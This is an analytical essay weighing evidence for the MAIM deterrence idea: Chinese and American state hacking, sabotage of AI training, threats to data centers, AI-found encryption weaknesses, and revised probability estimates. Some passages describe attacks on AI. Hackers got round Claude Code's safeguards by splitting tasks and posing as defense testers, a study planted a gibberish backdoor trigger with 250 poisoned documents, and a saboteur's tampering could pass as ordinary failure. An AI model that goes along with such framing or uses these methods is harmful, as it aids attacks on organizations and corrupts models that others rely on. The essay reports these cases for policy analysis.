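Hackers can do damage from abroad, and China has already gained access to systems that American data centers depend on. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. They stole little that was useful for espionage, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. They stayed in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

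Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, collected call records and got into systems police use for wiretaps. Salt Typhoon was spying, whereas Volt Typhoon is much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, because they list sabotage of the power supply as one form of attack. Many large AI sites have their own generators, though, so cutting off grid power might not stop a training run.

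Beijing denies responsibility for both campaigns, but The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting to Volt Typhoon at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. This is the best evidence that China uses the possibility of sabotage to influence Washington. But the warning concerned Taiwan rather than AI, and it was so indirect that the Americans had to infer it.

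China makes similar accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games and on infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the National Time Service Center, which supplies the precise time that Chinese power grids, banks and telephone networks rely on. China published some technical details of the second case, but outsiders could not confirm that the NSA was responsible, though Stuxnet showed that the United States has the skill to carry out such attacks.

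AI is reducing the human work such operations require. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was testing a client's defenses. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the hackers made only a few important decisions in each attack. They got into a small number of the targets, and Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic could observe the attacks because the hackers were using its product, so a government planning secret sabotage would be wiser to run a model on its own computers.

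British officials think it highly likely that China will frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the claim in November 2026 as an unfounded smear and called for UN rules on AI and hacking, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

The AI companies seem vulnerable to state hackers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta cites a December 2026 report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3, the standard meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. If that is correct, Chinese intelligence could probably learn much about unreleased models, as MAIM requires.

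### How much could a saboteur slow a training run?

A single insider can disrupt training for some time. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Chinese media reported that the intern had altered shared code, and that colleagues had spent weeks trying to work out why their experiments gave erratic results. ByteDance said the sabotage affected one research project and not its main language models, and called reports of losses of tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. It sued the intern for about $1.1 million.

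Training runs fail so often that sabotage could pass for bad luck, but sabotage that subtle is unlikely to cause a six-month delay. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. Its engineers saved copies of the model frequently and lost less than 10% of the time. If a saboteur had secretly doubled the number of failures and each had wasted as much time as the real ones, Meta would have lost at most another five or six days. Sabotage on a scale that could cause a six-month delay would likely make engineers suspicious.

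Tampering with training data could do more lasting harm. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number stayed about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much text. An attacker could post such documents on the internet without hacking anyone. Gibberish would be only a nuisance, however, and nobody has shown that the same method works for more dangerous behavior in the largest models.

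Delaney suggests that China could also falsely claim to have planted hidden flaws in an American model. The model's owner would struggle to disprove the claim, and generals might be reluctant to rely on the model. Such a claim would take Beijing almost no effort, though Washington would probably stop believing these claims after the first few.

### Has anyone attacked an AI project to stop it?

No government is widely known to have sabotaged, or publicly threatened to sabotage, a rival's frontier AI project to keep it from succeeding. The closest public threat came from Iran on April 3, 2026, when a general in its Revolutionary Guard released a video with satellite images of Stargate, the $30 billion data center campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI has described the project as part of its plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity", according to TechRadar's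 *Iran is threatening to bomb the $30 billion Stargate AI data center*.

Iran threatened a site where a company might one day train a frontier model. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the threat was conditional on American attacks against Iranian power plants. The United States could have met that condition by leaving the plants alone, whatever models OpenAI trained. MAIM would require a threat conditional on the AI work itself, so that stopping the work would prevent the attack.

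DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, just as its R1 model was becoming famous. Chinese state media cited a security company that had traced some of the attacks to internet addresses in the United States. The addresses are weak evidence of who was behind the attacks, because hackers routinely take over other people's computers. The attacks affected DeepSeek's service for customers and are not known to have interfered with its training.

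The scarcity of public reports is better evidence against open attacks than covert ones. A missile strike on a data center in Texas would be in the news within minutes, so it is safe to conclude that there hasn't been one. Covert tampering can go unnoticed for much longer. Stuxnet had been damaging Iranian centrifuges for about a year before a security company in Belarus identified it in 2010. A company that discovers tampering with its AI training may also keep quiet to protect its reputation, and the government may want to hide how much it knows.

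Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a government has secretly sabotaged a rival's AI training. If such an operation would become public only 10% of the time, the absence of public reports is 90% likely if the sabotage happened and certain if it didn't. That absence should lower the estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

Silence about threats is somewhat more informative, because a threat can't deter anyone who hasn't heard it. Beijing could have sent a private warning, but little that American leaders or company heads have done suggests they received one.

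### Did fear of sabotage hold anyone back?

AI companies have mostly advertised their most provocative work, though they would have reason to hide it if they feared sabotage. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and one that could do research fully on its own by March 2028. The second goal is close to the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a red line, so Altman was in effect announcing a plan to cross it. China is not known to have objected.

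The companies have been almost as open about where they build. OpenAI and its partners announced five new American sites for their Stargate program in September 2025, naming the county or town for most of them. Meta has publicized a campus in Louisiana that it says could eventually use five gigawatts, as much as several large cities. This openness fits Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation that AI sites be visible and exposed, but the companies were seeking cheap land, electricity and local support rather than trying to reassure Beijing.

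Some companies have begun to spread training across several sites. In November 2025, Microsoft connected large data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same model because no single site could get enough power and land. The arrangement would also make one attack less damaging. Tencent has a data center in tunnels inside a mountain in Guizhou, but it began testing the site in 2018, before anyone had proposed MAIM.

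The Gulf strikes have led to more open discussion of how to protect data centers. Kahn reports that a former White House technology official suggested missile defenses for those in the Middle East, and Goldman reports that insurance there has become much more expensive and is sometimes unavailable. AI companies could eventually respond by building elsewhere or fortifying their sites. The Gulf governments remain committed to their AI plans.

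Companies have shown restraint for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found its Astra model's hacking skills were at a "critical" level and would at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest abilities. OpenAI worried about what customers might do with the model. Company heads who called for a slowdown that month talked about losing control of AI rather than Chinese attacks.

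Supporters of MAIM can reasonably reply that the threat may not have been tested, since they never expected rivals to attack ordinary progress and no company has yet handed all of its research to AI. The prediction that governments will respond when a recursion begins could therefore still be right. But the reply is a weaker defense of the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because a threat that already worked should be affecting plans to start a recursion.

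### The encryption warning of December 2026

American companies have recently disclosed a capability that could worry Beijing more than any data center. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. In RSA, for instance, a computer publishes the product of two enormous primes and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who found a fast way to recover the primes could read messages meant for that computer and forge its digital signature, which other machines use to check that a software update is genuine. Forged updates would be an effective way to sabotage a rival's power plants or AI projects.

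*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, described two AI-assisted attacks on cryptographic methods. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other affected a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published the details because neither attack threatened systems in use.

It handled the next discovery very differently. On December 2, the NSA told the operators of sensitive American government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind that encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies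 didn't name the affected systems and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that an official at Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat. American agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, thinks many people overlooked that phrase in their alarm. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic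 AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that one of the most common forms of RSA remains unbroken.

Beijing has reason to be uneasy. The US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and may know which systems they affect. China's own standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses elliptic curves, so a weakness in that mathematics might extend to Chinese systems. The United States is also ahead in replacing the old methods. It finished its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, while China is still testing 119 proposals for its national standards. Until China finishes one, its agencies have no national alternative if they don't want to use American standards.

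Chinese researchers are using AI for similar work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at universities in Finland and China had collected 556 security findings about the 119 proposals by November 30, and credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of them, including 25 critical ones. A model from Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. This suggests that an American monopoly on AI codebreaking would be temporary, though it doesn't show that China has caught up, because finding flaws in experimental systems is generally easier than breaking ones that experts have attacked for decades.

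The disclosure was also odd for a country seeking dominance. An intelligence agency that wanted to read everyone's secrets would have preferred to keep the weaknesses quiet for as long as possible. Washington gave up part of that advantage by urging everyone to change their encryption. It could still exploit the weaknesses until people switched, and messages that spies have already collected will stay vulnerable even after that.

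The Chinese state broadcaster's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (CGTN, 2026) reported the warning promptly, on December 4. On December 7, Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by China's science ministry, pointed out that the American statements referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. Its reporter concluded that American companies had made other breakthroughs, probably more dangerous than the encryption papers Anthropic had published in late November. The Chinese government does not appear to have reacted officially by that date, and it made no public threat or demand, but this is too short a time to show that it is unconcerned.

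### What happens to Delaney's three probabilities?

Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Recent events raise this estimate. Besides the spy chief's public warning about American models, Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Beijing privately feared the model, which it could not use. The encryption discoveries give Beijing another reason to worry about what American companies have not released. The increase should be small because all of this evidence concerns hacking and Delaney had already allowed for growing Chinese awareness. Assuming these signs of fear were 90% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, the estimate would rise to 75%.

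Delaney put the chance that China would delay American AI by six months at 60% if it does expect such a loss. Volt Typhoon and the Gulf strikes make the attacks look easier, but quick rebuilding, saved copies of models and the number of leading American companies make a long delay look harder. There is still little evidence about whether China would dare to attack. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. The Gulf strikes and the private warning in Geneva both fit that view, so the 60% may combine a low chance in peacetime with a high one during a war. There is no good reason to change the overall figure.

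Delaney last estimated a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which should probably fall slightly. Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, and Goldman reports that the United States responded to Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data center. This is weak evidence because a president might be much more careful with China, which has nuclear weapons. Washington may also doubt Chinese threats because, as Delaney points out, China didn't act on many of its past "final warnings". If Trump's remark and the attack were 50% likely from a government that would back down and 60% likely from one that wouldn't, the chance would fall from 60% to about 56%.

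| | Delaney's estimate | After the events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power** | 70% | 75% |
| **China then delays American AI by six months** | 60% | 60% |
| **The United States then backs down** | 60% | 56% |
| **All three** | 25% | 25% |

China now seems somewhat more likely to feel threatened by American AI, and the United States somewhat less likely to yield, so the chance that sabotage leads to a slowdown is about the same as before. The chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to yield has risen from about 17% to 20%. The updated figures depend on illustrative guesses about how likely the evidence was, but moderate changes to those guesses would not change the pattern.
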